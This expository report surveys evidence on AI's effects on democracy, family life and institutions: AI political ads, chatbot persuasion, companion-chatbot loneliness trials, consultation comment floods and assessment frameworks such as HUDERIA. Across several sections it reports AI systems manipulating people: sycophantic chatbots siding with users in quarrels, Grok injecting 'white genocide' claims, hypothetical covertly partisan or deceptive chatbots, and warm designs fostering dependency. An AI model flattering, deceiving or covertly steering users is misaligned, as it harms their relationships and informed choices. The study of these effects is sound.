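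By 2026 AI had become a normal part of political advertising in the United States. By May, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political ads, had found 33 that used AI. By early September it had found at least 164, which accounted for just under $80 million in spending (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). The project calls this an undercount because it relies on news reports, disclaimers and what its staff can spot. Most of the ads and most of the spending supported Republicans.

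The total is a poor measure of how much deception took place. Campaigns used AI for everything from animated satire to realistic deepfakes, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The Wesleyan project is also more likely to miss ads without a disclaimer, so its count cannot show how often campaigns hid their use of AI. A useful count would separate undisclosed uses that mislead hardly anyone about a candidate, such as an AI picture of a wheat field, from those that could mislead a great many people, such as a fake speech.

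Rules on such ads were patchy, and the Texas Tribune called AI in political advertising a "free-for-all". Texas bans political deepfakes only in the 30 days before an election. In June, months before the vote, AI-made ads that included fake footage of a Senate candidate had already appeared on Facebook users' screens about 1.4 million times, according to PolitiFact. That total may count the same person several times.

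Neither the money nor the appearances show how many votes the ads changed. The effect may be small, as it usually is for political advertising. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* points to growing evidence that such ads can even backfire on their sponsors, partly because Americans distrust AI. The chatbot experiments do not show effects on votes in real elections either, since they recorded only opinions, preferences, petitions and donations.

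### When persuasion becomes a harm to legitimacy

The size of a shift in opinion is a poor measure of harm to democracy, because democratic politics depends on people changing each other's minds. A voter who hears accurate arguments from a chatbot and decides she was wrong about basic income has not lost anything, however far her answer moves on the scale. The conversation assistant, by contrast, improved political discussion without changing opinions. To judge whether a shift is harmful, an assessor needs to know how the chatbot caused it and who was able to use the chatbot.

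Deception is the clearest reason to call persuasion a harm, because citizens who believe something false about a candidate are less able to vote for what they want. Researchers could test for deception by checking what people know after talking with a chatbot. Suppose one group talks with a chatbot that may use only verified claims, and another talks with an unrestricted version. Both groups move 10 points towards a candidate, but 10% of the first group are wrong about the candidate's record, compared with 30% of the second. The unrestricted chatbot has misled an extra 20 people in every 100, and researchers who compared only the groups' opinions would miss this.

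Hiding a chatbot's political bias can be a harm even when every claim it makes is true. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about subjects such as baseball, and users could see that something was wrong. If a company had quietly instructed a chatbot to favour one party, its users would not have known to allow for the bias or switch to another product. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors put the same questions to chatbots over time and check whether the answers become more political.

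Labeling a message as AI-written would not be enough. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that such labels have not been found to make messages less persuasive, and readers can't learn from a label who wants to persuade them or why. Disclosure would still matter to someone who thinks voters have a right to know, but it should not count as evidence that the influence is gone.

Unequal access is harder to judge. Suppose two parties can each use a chatbot to win over 2,000 voters, so their efforts cancel out. If the developer lets only one of them use it, that party gains 2,000 votes without having better arguments. Differences in how persuasive products are could matter too. In the tuition experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 shifted support by 22.4 percentage points and Grok 4 by 18.8.

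But campaigns had unequal budgets long before chatbots, so the assessor would have to show that AI made the inequality worse. AI might reduce it if small charities and local activists could afford the equivalent of a professional canvasser. The Republican lead in AI-made ads does not settle this, because Democrats may have had access to the same tools and used them less.

Alarming reports about AI-made content could also lower trust in elections, an effect that none of these tests would detect. *AI-Generated Political Information and Democracy* sets out the design of a registered experiment in which participants read reports of an investigation into AI-made content in an election campaign. The reports differ on how common the content was and whether voters could recognise it. Participants then say how far they trust the result and whether they see the election as legitimate. If alarming reports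 lower that trust when the fakes changed few minds, the public has lost some of its trust in a sound election. To repair the damage, officials would need to publish good evidence of how little effect the fakes had, as well as removing them.

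## Defining and measuring harm to family and community life

Researchers can measure persuasion in a single participant, but a marriage or friendship involves at least two people, and asking only one of them how they feel may not reveal damage to the relationship. An assessor therefore has to decide what AI could harm in family and community life before choosing what to measure.

### What AI could set back

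In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby and colleagues (2022) reviewed computing research and sorted the harms it described into five types. One is interpersonal harm, which occurs when algorithms "adversely shape relations between people or communities". It includes loss of control over one's life, violence that technology makes easier, damage to health and well-being, and violations of privacy. In one example, a woman's former partner uses an app to control the air conditioning in her car. In another, a shop's data analysis reveals a daughter's pregnancy to her father.

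A relationship that simply weakens does not fit any of these categories. A man who stops phoning his sister because a chatbot now answers his questions may still have his privacy, health and control over his life. The right to respect for private and family life does not help much either, since he made the choice himself. Shelby and colleagues warn that any list of harms can distract people from those it leaves out.

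A fuller list could start from what people get out of their relationships and local groups:

| What people have an interest in | How AI might set it back | What a researcher could record |
|---|---|---|
| Time and attention within the family | A father talks to a chatbot during the hour he used to spend with his children | Time together, as both he and the children report it |
| Parents' ability to raise their children | A child tells a chatbot about bullying, and the parents never hear of it | How many serious problems parents learn about in time to help |
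| Willingness to repair quarrels | A chatbot assures each of two sisters that she is in the right | Whether the sisters are speaking again a month later |
| Care | A son leaves a chatbot to keep his mother company and visits less | Visits and practical help |
| Friendship | Colleagues stop asking one another for advice | How many people someone could call in an emergency |
| Membership in local groups | A gardener asks a chatbot for help instead of joining a gardening club | Attendance and the number of volunteers |

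AI could also improve everything on this list. If it does the father's paperwork, he may have more time for his children. And some people who use chatbots would otherwise be watching television, not talking to their families.

### Harm to a mind and harm to a relationship

Harm to a relationship reduces what people can rely on one another for. It can happen while everyone is content, so it differs from psychological harm, which concerns how someone feels.

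Suppose two brothers talk every Sunday, mostly because the older one needs help with his accounts. A chatbot takes over the accounts, and the calls drop to two a year. Both men are busy and in good spirits, so a survey of their moods would not detect a problem. Then the older brother has a stroke, and the younger one doesn't find out for a month. Well before the stroke, each man had lost a brother who would notice if something was wrong. But if they would have drifted apart anyway, the chatbot did not cause that loss.

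People's own accounts may not reveal this kind of change. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study of young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions, reports that some spent more and more time with their companion and less with friends. Yet participants saw these relationships as suited to their mental health needs, and some used a companion to help them keep up with treatment or cope between therapy sessions.

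A good study therefore measures both people's feelings and their relationships. Loneliness scales measure how isolated people feel. Other questionnaires, such as the Lubben scale, cover how many relatives and friends people see, confide in and could turn to for help. The brothers might report little loneliness but score badly on the second kind of questionnaire. Even that kind usually records only one person's side of a relationship, as researchers rarely survey the other person.

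### Whether chatbots relieve loneliness or add to it

Chatbots can make people feel less lonely for a while. In a week-long experiment reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024), people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot, and on most days they were then less lonely than a control group. But the control group also became less lonely over the week, so part of the improvement probably came from taking part in the study. The researchers also analysed only people who completed all seven days, and these may have been the people who enjoyed the chatbot most.

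*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average but socialised slightly less with other people. Every participant used a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out other causes of these changes, such as holidays or the time of year.

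People who used ChatGPT more each day finished the trial lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers controlled for how they had scored at the start. This does not show that heavy use caused the problems, because participants decided how long to talk. Someone whose partner moved out in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. The effects of conversation topic are better evidence of cause, because the researchers randomly assigned people to discuss personal topics or to choose their own. Those assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those with a free choice, but less dependent on the chatbot.

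Measuring a chatbot's effect requires a comparison group that does not use one. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had people either chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or play word games. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships among 183 participants over 21 days. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. A trial of that size could easily miss a small effect, but the result counts against the idea that companion chatbots are unusually addictive for most people.

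In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how a chatbot's personality affects its users. They adjusted a model's internal workings to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked with one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Compared with the colder versions, the warmer ones left people about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and made them keener to seek AI companionship in future. The warmer versions had no detectable effect on emotional health or on social health, a measure that combined loneliness with social ties.

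About 23% of participants came to like the AI less while missing it more, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate one extra case for every 11 people who discuss emotional subjects with a warmer version instead of politics with a colder one. At that rate, there would be about 91,000 extra cases among a million such users. The pattern is not a medical diagnosis, and the estimate compares two kinds of chatbot use, so it cannot show how many cases there would be without chatbots.

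Attachment was strongest with moderately warm versions, and the typical model released in 2025 was closer to that level than to either extreme. Companies often train models on people's reactions to single conversations. Kirk and colleagues found that the warmer versions had their greatest advantage in the first conversation and lost most of it within a month, so this kind of training probably makes models warmer than people want in the long run.

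In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, people who were more involved with chatbots spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. This fits the worry that chatbots displace human company, but the researchers measured all three at the same time, so people may instead have turned to chatbots because they had less company. The study also lost 63% of its original participants, and those who had stopped using chatbots or were doing badly may have been less likely to reply.

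Many parents worry most about teenagers, but teenagers are largely missing from these trials. Zhang and colleagues cite a national survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, and more than half did so at least a few times a month. The survey shows that use is common, but not whether it replaces friends. The three-quarters could include both a teenager who spends ten minutes joking with a fictional character and one who confides in a chatbot every night.

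### What happened when people gave up AI

Most people use chatbots for practical tasks rather than for company. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of use also affects relationships. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, 84% of whom used it most often for productivity. A browser extension blocked more than 30 AI services for two weeks in one group and for one day in the other.

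The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary, and 0.10 is a small difference.) They also saw people in person more often and felt more supported. They did not work noticeably more or less, and their mood and general well-being did not detectably change. Researchers should measure relationships separately from happiness, because a trial that recorded only well-being would have found no effect here.

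Some participants explained the change by saying they had turned to relatives for recipes or to colleagues for ideas. About 8% of the comments from the two-week group described turning to people for something they would otherwise have sought from AI, while 42% described little or no change in their social lives. If the explanation is right, a chatbot can weaken ties just by being convenient to ask, even if it never imitates a friend. Tests for emotional reliance, like OpenAI's, would miss that effect.

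The trial has several weaknesses. People knew which group they were in, and those who give up a technology for two weeks may expect to become more sociable and try to. The two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for complying, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, against 14% of the two-week group. Among those who finished, 19% of the two-week group had used AI when they were not supposed to, which would tend to shrink the measured effect. The gap in loneliness was still there two weeks after the trial, but only 442 people answered the follow-up survey.

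### Advice about quarrels

People also ask AI what to do about the other people in their lives. Estimates of how many do so depend on what the survey asks. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 30% of teenagers had serious conversations with AI instead of with people. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 12% of American teenagers turn to chatbots for personal support.

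"Sycophantic" AI flatters its users or agrees with them too readily. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, yet the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The gap between the models and the forum is large, though newer models may flatter less and the Reddit users had heard only one side of each dispute.

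Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the first, participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read AI advice that either supported them or agreed with the forum. Those who read the flattering advice were 28% less willing to apologise or put things right. In the second, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. The flattering version made them 10% less willing to repair the relationship and 25% more convinced that they had been right. They also rated its answers as better and were more inclined to use it again.

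These experiments measured intentions, and nobody checked whether participants later apologised. The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of flattery, because the other advice in the first experiment told people they were wrong. A neutral adviser might have produced a smaller difference.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial in which 1,364 American adults discussed personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. Those with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, though they spent just as much time with other people. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people they knew, and this seemed to explain part of their lower satisfaction. Three weeks of agreement from a chatbot may have made friends who sometimes disagree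 less appealing.

Another experiment by the same team, with 1,099 people, found that one conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's point of view less. The evidence that flattery makes quarrels harder to resolve is therefore mixed. There is stronger evidence that it makes users more confident in their own behaviour than that it makes them more hostile towards anyone else.

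Repairing a relationship isn't always good, either. Cheng and colleagues deliberately used fairly minor conflicts, where an apology is usually harmless. But someone with a violent partner may need to hear that leaving is reasonable, and a test that rewarded a chatbot for encouraging reconciliation would penalise that answer. A better test would include both kinds of case and check whether the chatbot tells them apart.

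Letting users choose their chatbot will not solve the problem. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, not that its advice was the most useful.

### From one trial to ten million users

Suppose 10 million people use a chatbot as regularly as Zhao and colleagues' participants, and the loneliest 20%, or 2 million, count as lonely. If giving up the chatbot lowered everyone's loneliness by the trial's 0.10 standard deviations, and loneliness scores follow a bell curve, the share above the same threshold would fall to about 17.3%, and about 270,000 fewer people would count as lonely.

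That figure depends heavily on the assumptions behind it:

| What changes in the calculation | People who would no longer count as lonely |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 270,000 |
| "Lonely" means the loneliest 5% instead of 20% | About 95,000 |
| Only 3 million of the users resemble the trial's participants, and the rest are unaffected | About 80,000 |
| The true effect is 0.01, near the bottom of the trial's margin of error | About 30,000 |
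| The true effect is 0.19, near the top of that margin | About 490,000 |

The most doubtful assumption is that everyone's score moves by the same amount. If the whole benefit went to people who were not lonely to begin with, the average could fall by 0.10 without anyone crossing the cutoff for loneliness. Participants also gave up AI while their friends and colleagues kept using it, so the trial cannot show what would happen if everyone stopped. People might have more requests for help to answer and more reasons to meet, or they might just be busier.

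The calculation also leaves out what people would lose by giving up AI. Zhao and colleagues don't recommend giving it up, because it has real benefits. They suggest designing assistants that encourage contact with other people. A company could test this by randomly giving some users an assistant that occasionally suggests asking a colleague, then comparing their social contact with that of other users. If such a design had a fifth of the effect of giving up AI, about 55,000 of the 10 million users would no longer count as lonely.

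### Applying the UK's Family Test

The British prime minister David Cameron announced the Family Test in August 2014, promising that the government would examine every domestic policy for its effect on families (House of Commons Library, 2019). The test consisted of five questions about family relationships for officials to consider while developing a policy. *The Family Test* (2021), a later version of the guidance, covered step-parents, separated families, same-sex couples and friends who look after children, and gave no standard definition of a family. The government replaced the test with new guidance on 1 September 2026, according to the update history of its *Family test* (2026) page.

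The 2021 questions work reasonably well for a product. Suppose a company plans to sell adults a companion chatbot that speaks warmly, remembers past conversations and sends a message if a user has been away for a day. An assessor might record the following:

| Subject of the question | Possible harm | Possible benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Forming a family | Users put off dating because the chatbot is easier company | A shy user practises talking about feelings |
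| Major changes, such as a birth or bereavement | A new mother confides in it and never meets other parents | A widower has someone to talk to at 3 a.m. |
| Playing a full part in family life | A father answers its messages during dinner | It helps him organise his mother's care |
| Couples separating | It always takes the user's side, and a quarrel gets worse | It helps someone leave a violent partner |
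| Families most at risk of breakdown | A user with depression withdraws from worried relatives | It persuades the user to see a doctor |

The evidence for these entries is uneven. The experiments on flattering advice are relevant to the fourth question, and the year-long Character.AI survey is relevant to the third, although it cannot show cause and effect. There is much less evidence about families already in difficulty. Kirk and colleagues, for example, studied the general population and warn that vulnerable users may react differently.

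If the overall effect looks negative, under the guidance officials should record it, consult experts and reconsider the policy. Here, the company might drop the messages that call users back, because they compete most directly with the people in the room, and then test the chatbot with and without them. But the Family Test has no pass or fail result, so it could not stop the launch. It also does not cover how likely or severe each effect is, so the company would have to work that out separately to compare the chatbot's risks with other risks.

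The test has a mixed record in government. *Introducing the Family Test* (2014), a blog post about its development, acknowledged that some people expected a "tick box exercise". Departments could choose whether to publish their answers, and *The Family Test*, a guide by the law firm Paradigm Family Law, notes that relatively few have appeared. An assessment of a policy on mediation for separating couples, also titled *The Family Test*, answered the question about forming families with "None" because the policy applied only after a separation. That answer is sensible, but a company assessing its own product could also write "None" and would have a stronger incentive to do so.

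The questions also cover family life much better than community life. The 2021 guidance discusses loneliness and mentions support networks, but none of its five questions is about friends, neighbours or local clubs. Someone assessing the companion chatbot would need to add one. The questions may also need to be answered separately for children. Save the Children's *UK* (2014), a blog post on the test, complained that discussions of family policy often focus on adults and leave out the child's perspective. The father's chatbot might improve his mood but leave his daughter with less of his attention.

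### Whose idea of family counts

Cameron said in a speech that the government should not do something if it "undermines commitment" or stops families from being together, so he did not present the test as neutral. The Centre for Social Justice (2019), a British think tank, quotes the speech in its review of the test. The later guidance is more cautious and accepts that separating can be the right choice for a couple and their children. Both versions still assume that a government should support strong family relationships.

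Many family-policy advocates want it to go further. After hearing from hundreds of families, the Children's Commissioner for England, who speaks for children, recommended making strong families an explicit aim of public policy. The Commissioner complained that officials too often think of "households" or "service users" instead of parents and children. Under this view, an AI company would have to show how its product affects relationships, even if each user is satisfied.

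Religious thinkers have a further reason to care about contented users. Catholic teaching, for example, treats family ties as good in themselves. On that view, the two brothers who stopped talking lost something valuable even if neither of them missed it or fell ill. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI.

Liberals object that this gives the state, or a technology company, the power to enforce one idea of a good family. *Who Cares about Family Policy in the UK?* (Social Policy Blog, 2026), based on work by the Oxford professor Mary Daly, describes how far the state should intervene in family life as a basic question of family policy. An adult may have good reasons to prefer an evening with a chatbot to an evening with relatives. A chatbot that kept urging a gay teenager to confide in hostile parents could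 do serious damage. The right to private and family life supports the objection, because a law that limited how long adults could talk to a chatbot at home would interfere with their private lives.

The objection is weaker against changes to a chatbot's design, because no design is neutral. A company has to decide how warm its chatbot is, whether it agrees with users and whether it messages them unprompted. Kirk and colleagues showed that changing a chatbot's warmth alters how attached people become. A company that refuses to consider relationships will still affect them, probably in whatever way keeps people using the product.

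Legislators find it easier to act on behalf of children, because few people expect children to look after their own interests. Australia's parliament could pass a law to keep under-16s off social media without agreeing on what a good family is. The law still involved a judgement about who should be in charge, because it took the decision away from parents who would have allowed it. A similar age limit for companion chatbots would also rely on weaker evidence than its supporters might like, because the main trials have studied adults.

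One way to reduce the disagreement is to measure harm against what people themselves want, which avoids having to define a good friendship. A company could ask new users how often they would like to see their friends, then check three months later how often they do. Suppose 40% of people with the companion chatbot are seeing friends less than they wanted, compared with 30% of a randomly chosen group without it. The chatbot has then left 10 more people in every 100 worse off by their own standards.

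This measure would not count the two brothers as harmed, because they never wanted more phone calls. A liberal would probably accept that, but a Catholic might not. The measure could count the father's children as harmed if researchers asked them too. The children did not choose the chatbot, so if they want more time with their father and get less, a liberal has as much reason as anyone to care.

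## Assessing effects on institutions and whole societies

AI's effects on a court, a planning office or a parliament are harder to assess than its effects on a family. A researcher can learn a good deal about a family by questioning its members, but each person who deals with an institution sees only one case, and the damage may be spread too thinly for any of them to notice. Assessors can use several procedures for studying such effects, some of which long predate chatbots, and a few tools for measuring them.

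### Capability, human interaction and systemic impact

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, sort evaluations into three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. With misinformation, for example, evaluators can test how often a model states falsehoods (capability) and whether they mislead readers (human interaction). Whether a society then loses trust in its shared sources of information (systemic impact) also depends on conditions such as whether it has news organisations and fact-checkers that people believe.

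OpenAI's tests of how its models answer teenagers are capability evaluations in this scheme. The experiments on persuasion and loneliness studied human interaction.

Weidinger and colleagues gathered all the safety evaluations of generative AI that they knew of up to October 2023 and found that most examined only the model. Effects on a whole society are harder to study because many things change at once. An effect can be too small to detect in one person's conversations and still matter across a population, and some effects appear only after many people have started using a system. Even in hindsight, an effect may take a long time to establish. For example, people suspected for years that social media contributed to teenage eating disorders before there was good evidence of a link.

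Timing is another difficulty, which Weidinger and colleagues call Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, an assessment can still change its design, but few of its effects are visible. By the time more of them are, the design is harder to change. The dilemma is milder for AI than for a dam because developers can update software after release.

Responsibility for testing is also divided. A chart from Google DeepMind (2023) gives model developers the main responsibility for testing capability, companies that build applications the main responsibility for testing human interaction, and third parties such as governments the main responsibility for testing systemic impact. Governments have a duty to protect the public and can follow an effect for decades. But the arrangement is convenient for developers, and Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that application companies may hold the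 data on how people use a system, so a ministry that wants to know how many comments people draft with a chatbot may have to ask the company that sells it.

Developers publish little even about effects that are easier to test. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them independent. They scored the detail given on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental cost, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for a full account. Developers' reporting averaged 0.77 and outsiders' averaged 2.64. The gap overstates the difference in effort, because the researchers found outside studies by searching for each subject, while a developer's report scored 0 on every subject it left out.

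Damage to institutions is not one of the seven subjects. Reuel and colleagues excluded effects on society because these depend on how people use a model, so even this survey has no figure for systemic impact.

Their interviews with developers suggest difficulty is only part of the explanation. One developer said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, although developers had already shown they could report it. Companies might therefore not use a better method for measuring harm to institutions even if they had one.

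*Reality Check* (2025) similarly argues that tests confined to the technology miss human and societal factors in places such as schools and hospitals. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) draws three lessons from aerospace, transport and pharmaceuticals: evaluators need measures that apply to real-world performance, they have to keep refining those measures, and somebody has to set up institutions to do the work.

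### A consultation that overflows

A hypothetical agency has to read public comments before it makes a rule. Its staff can read 2,000 a day and used to receive 1,500. AI has made drafting so easy that 6,000 now arrive each day. The backlog grows by 4,000 a day and reaches 240,000 after 60 days, enough to take the staff 120 days to read.

Suppose every comment is truthful, relevant and within the length limit, and comes from a real person who has written only once. As with the letters to the town council, checking all 360,000 one at a time would reveal no broken rule. The harm comes from how fast the comments arrive. The agency has spare capacity for 500 comments a day, so it could absorb a rise of a third without any backlog.

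The agency might try a filter. Of the 360,000 comments, 90,000 would have arrived without AI. If the filter wrongly rejects 5% of those, it silences 4,500 people. To leave only as many comments as the staff can read in 60 days, it must also reject about 87% of the other 270,000. A more lenient filter would silence fewer of the original commenters but leave the staff with too much to read:

| | Strict filter | Lenient filter |
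|---|---|---|
| Original comments wrongly rejected | 4,500 (5%) | 900 (1%) |
| Extra comments let through | 34,500 (about 13%) | 108,000 (40%) |
| Comments left to read | 120,000 | 197,100 |
| Work left over after 60 days | None | About 39 days |

Some of the extra comments will come from people who could not have written without help, perhaps because they have little English or a disability. If they wrote a tenth of the 270,000, the strict filter would reject about 23,500 of their comments. These people are no worse off than before AI, when they were not taking part either, but they would have had a say in a consultation with enough staff. The agency needs to state which of these baselines it is using before it reports how many people the filter harmed.

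Real agencies have faced similar floods of comments. In 2017 America's Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stop internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million, and a college student who supported net neutrality used simple software to send more than 7 million.

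In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of the comments on the federal website. When Weiss asked people to pick out the machine-written ones, they did no better than chance. Weiss then withdrew his comments.

Both cases involved deception, so a rule against false identities would have covered them. The records requests that tied up election staff in Maricopa County are more like honest AI-assisted comments, in that people are entitled to make them, but they did not depend on AI. These cases show that volume can overwhelm an office and that staff cannot reliably recognise machine-written text, but not how often honest AI-assisted comments have done the same damage.

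Rejecting everything written with AI would not be a good solution. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that many agencies are legally required to accept and process what they receive, and that AI-text detectors become less accurate when the text has been lightly edited. Rejection would also shut out citizens who used a chatbot to write their letters, and who are still entitled to be heard.

An agency can instead choose a format that a large volume of text cannot overwhelm. Some online platforms have people vote on short statements and then look for points on which opposing groups agree. Organisers can also choose participants by lot, so that no campaign can swamp the discussion by sending more text. In 2024 Taiwan brought 447 randomly selected citizens into 44 online rooms to discuss fake advertisements that impersonated public figures, and AI combined their proposals the same day. Guzman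 Piedrahita and colleagues report that the resulting law had support from several parties and that such ads fell by 94% within a year, though that figure alone does not show how much of the fall the law caused.

### The Council of Europe's HUDERIA method

An agency could assess its filter before switching it on by using HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for examining an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) offers the method to companies as well as public bodies.

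The method has four parts. Assessors analyse the system and its setting, consult people it may affect, assess the effects in detail, and plan how to prevent or repair any damage. They then review their work as the system or its surroundings change. Early on, they also ask "zero questions" about whether to build the system at all, including whether existing methods would solve the problem better. For the agency, one such method might be hiring temporary readers.

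Assessors judge each possible harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability. Applied to the strict filter, the results might be:

| What assessors judge | The agency's filter |
|---|---|
| Scale: how serious is the harm? | Low for most people, who lose one chance to comment. Higher for someone whose livelihood depends on the rule |
| Scope: how many people does it affect, and for how long? | 4,500 original commenters in 60 days, and more if the agency keeps using the filter |
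| Reversibility: can anyone restore what people lost? | Yes, if staff keep the rejected comments and the consultation is still open. Hardly, once the rule is in force |
| Probability: how likely is it? | Nearly certain, since tests have shown a 5% error rate |

The Council of Europe leaves assessors to decide how to combine these answers. A team that gave most weight to scale might call the risk insignificant and stop, which the method allows. Another team might continue because the harm is nearly certain and soon becomes permanent. But the guidance suggests that for democracy, unlike for individual rights, assessors may look especially at effects that are widespread and long-lasting. That would favour continuing if the agency planned to use the filter for every future consultation.

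HUDERIA is most useful here for its questions about cumulative effects. One is whether a system could contribute to wider damage to democracy when people use it alongside other systems with similar functions. Suppose ten companies sell writing assistants, and each assistant accounts for 450 of the 4,500 extra comments a day. If only one assistant were on the market, the agency would receive 1,950 comments a day and read them all. Each company could therefore assess its own product and correctly find that it would cause no backlog, even though the ten products together produced a backlog of 240,000 comments.

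Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say that existing frameworks, including the Council of Europe's AI treaty, provide only limited tools for assessing such aggregate effects. The questions in HUDERIA partly address this criticism, but a company can't calculate the total effect without knowing how much its competitors' products add. Only the agency sees the total, and only after the comments arrive.

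The method's examples of threats to democracy are deception, manipulation and intimidation, and an honest comment involves none of these. A separate list of sensitive areas includes public consultations, so an assessor who used both lists would at least be reminded to consider them.

The lists' entries on family life mostly concern decisions by officials, such as those about custody, adoption and foster care, but also cover privacy in relationships. They include little about neighbours or local associations, though a framework for democracy could include them. Mentxaka and colleagues, for example, count fraternity among their five democratic principles and define it as solidarity, belonging, mutual support and respect for dignity.

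HUDERIA's main weakness is that it has no legal force, and countries that have joined the AI treaty may choose another method. It was also unfinished as of April 2026, when the Council of Europe had not yet written the detailed resources on consulting affected people and on who is responsible for what. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe launched HUDERIA Methodology for risk and impact assessment*, the Council of Europe launched an academy and an online platform in June 2025 to help people apply the method.

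### Rights assessments under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes one kind of assessment compulsory. Article 27 applies to public bodies and private providers of public services that use AI systems on most of the Act's high-risk list, and to companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first using such a system, they have to describe:

- how they will use it
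- how long and how often they will use it
- which groups of people it is likely to affect
- what specific harms those people may suffer
- how staff will oversee it
- what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain

They then notify a regulator of the results. The duty depends on the high-risk rules, so the delay of those rules to December 2027 postpones it too.

These headings would suit the city that replaced its housing officers with a secret ranking system. Before the system turned anyone down, the city would have to admit that applicants could not appeal. A reader of the assessment could also ask how staff were supposed to oversee rules that the supplier did not disclose.

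They suit the overflowing consultation much less well. The high-risk list includes neither sorting public comments nor helping people write them. The assessment also concerns harm to people, so it covers damage to an institution only where that damage affects someone's rights. Even for the housing system, the city would assess its own purchase and could go ahead without the regulator's approval. It could accurately describe a weak complaints process and still comply with Article 27, although other parts of the Act might require more.

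### What platforms report each year

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms and search engines to assess the risks they pose to elections and civic discourse at least once a year, and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must also reduce the risks they find. Independent auditors check their compliance, and the companies publish their reports. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules.

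This procedure suits damage to institutions better than a rights assessment does, because a company has to consider the whole service and not just one use of it. Companies also repeat the procedure every year, so they could notice that a harmless feature had become a problem as more people used it.

The companies published their first reports in late November 2024. The reports covered risks to elections and described measures such as removing false information about how to vote, but they gave outsiders little data to judge how much risk remained.

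A Romanian election that month showed why it matters that the reports gave limited attention to the services' design. Călin Georgescu, a little-known candidate, won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November after a surge of attention on TikTok. The constitutional court annulled the vote on 6 December. On 17 December the Commission opened an investigation into whether TikTok had properly assessed and limited risks to elections, including the risk that people could use coordinated or automated activity to manipulate its recommendations. An assessor who looked only for posts that broke the rules could miss such manipulation, since many of the posts might be individually acceptable.

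A yearly report is also slow compared with an election campaign. The Commission recommended in its 2024 guidelines that platforms prepare for particular elections and review their performance afterwards, which should produce more useful evidence than a general statement about civic discourse.

Under the same law, approved researchers have been able to request internal platform data to study these risks since October 2025. This partly addresses the problem that companies hold the information governments need. But this access does not cover writing assistants outside very large platforms or search engines.

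### Social impact assessment for large projects

Social impact assessment, which planners use to study damage to communities, developed in the 1970s, after the United States began to require environmental studies of major federal projects. Assessors describe a community before a project starts, work out with its members how the project might change their lives, plan how to limit the damage, and monitor what happens.

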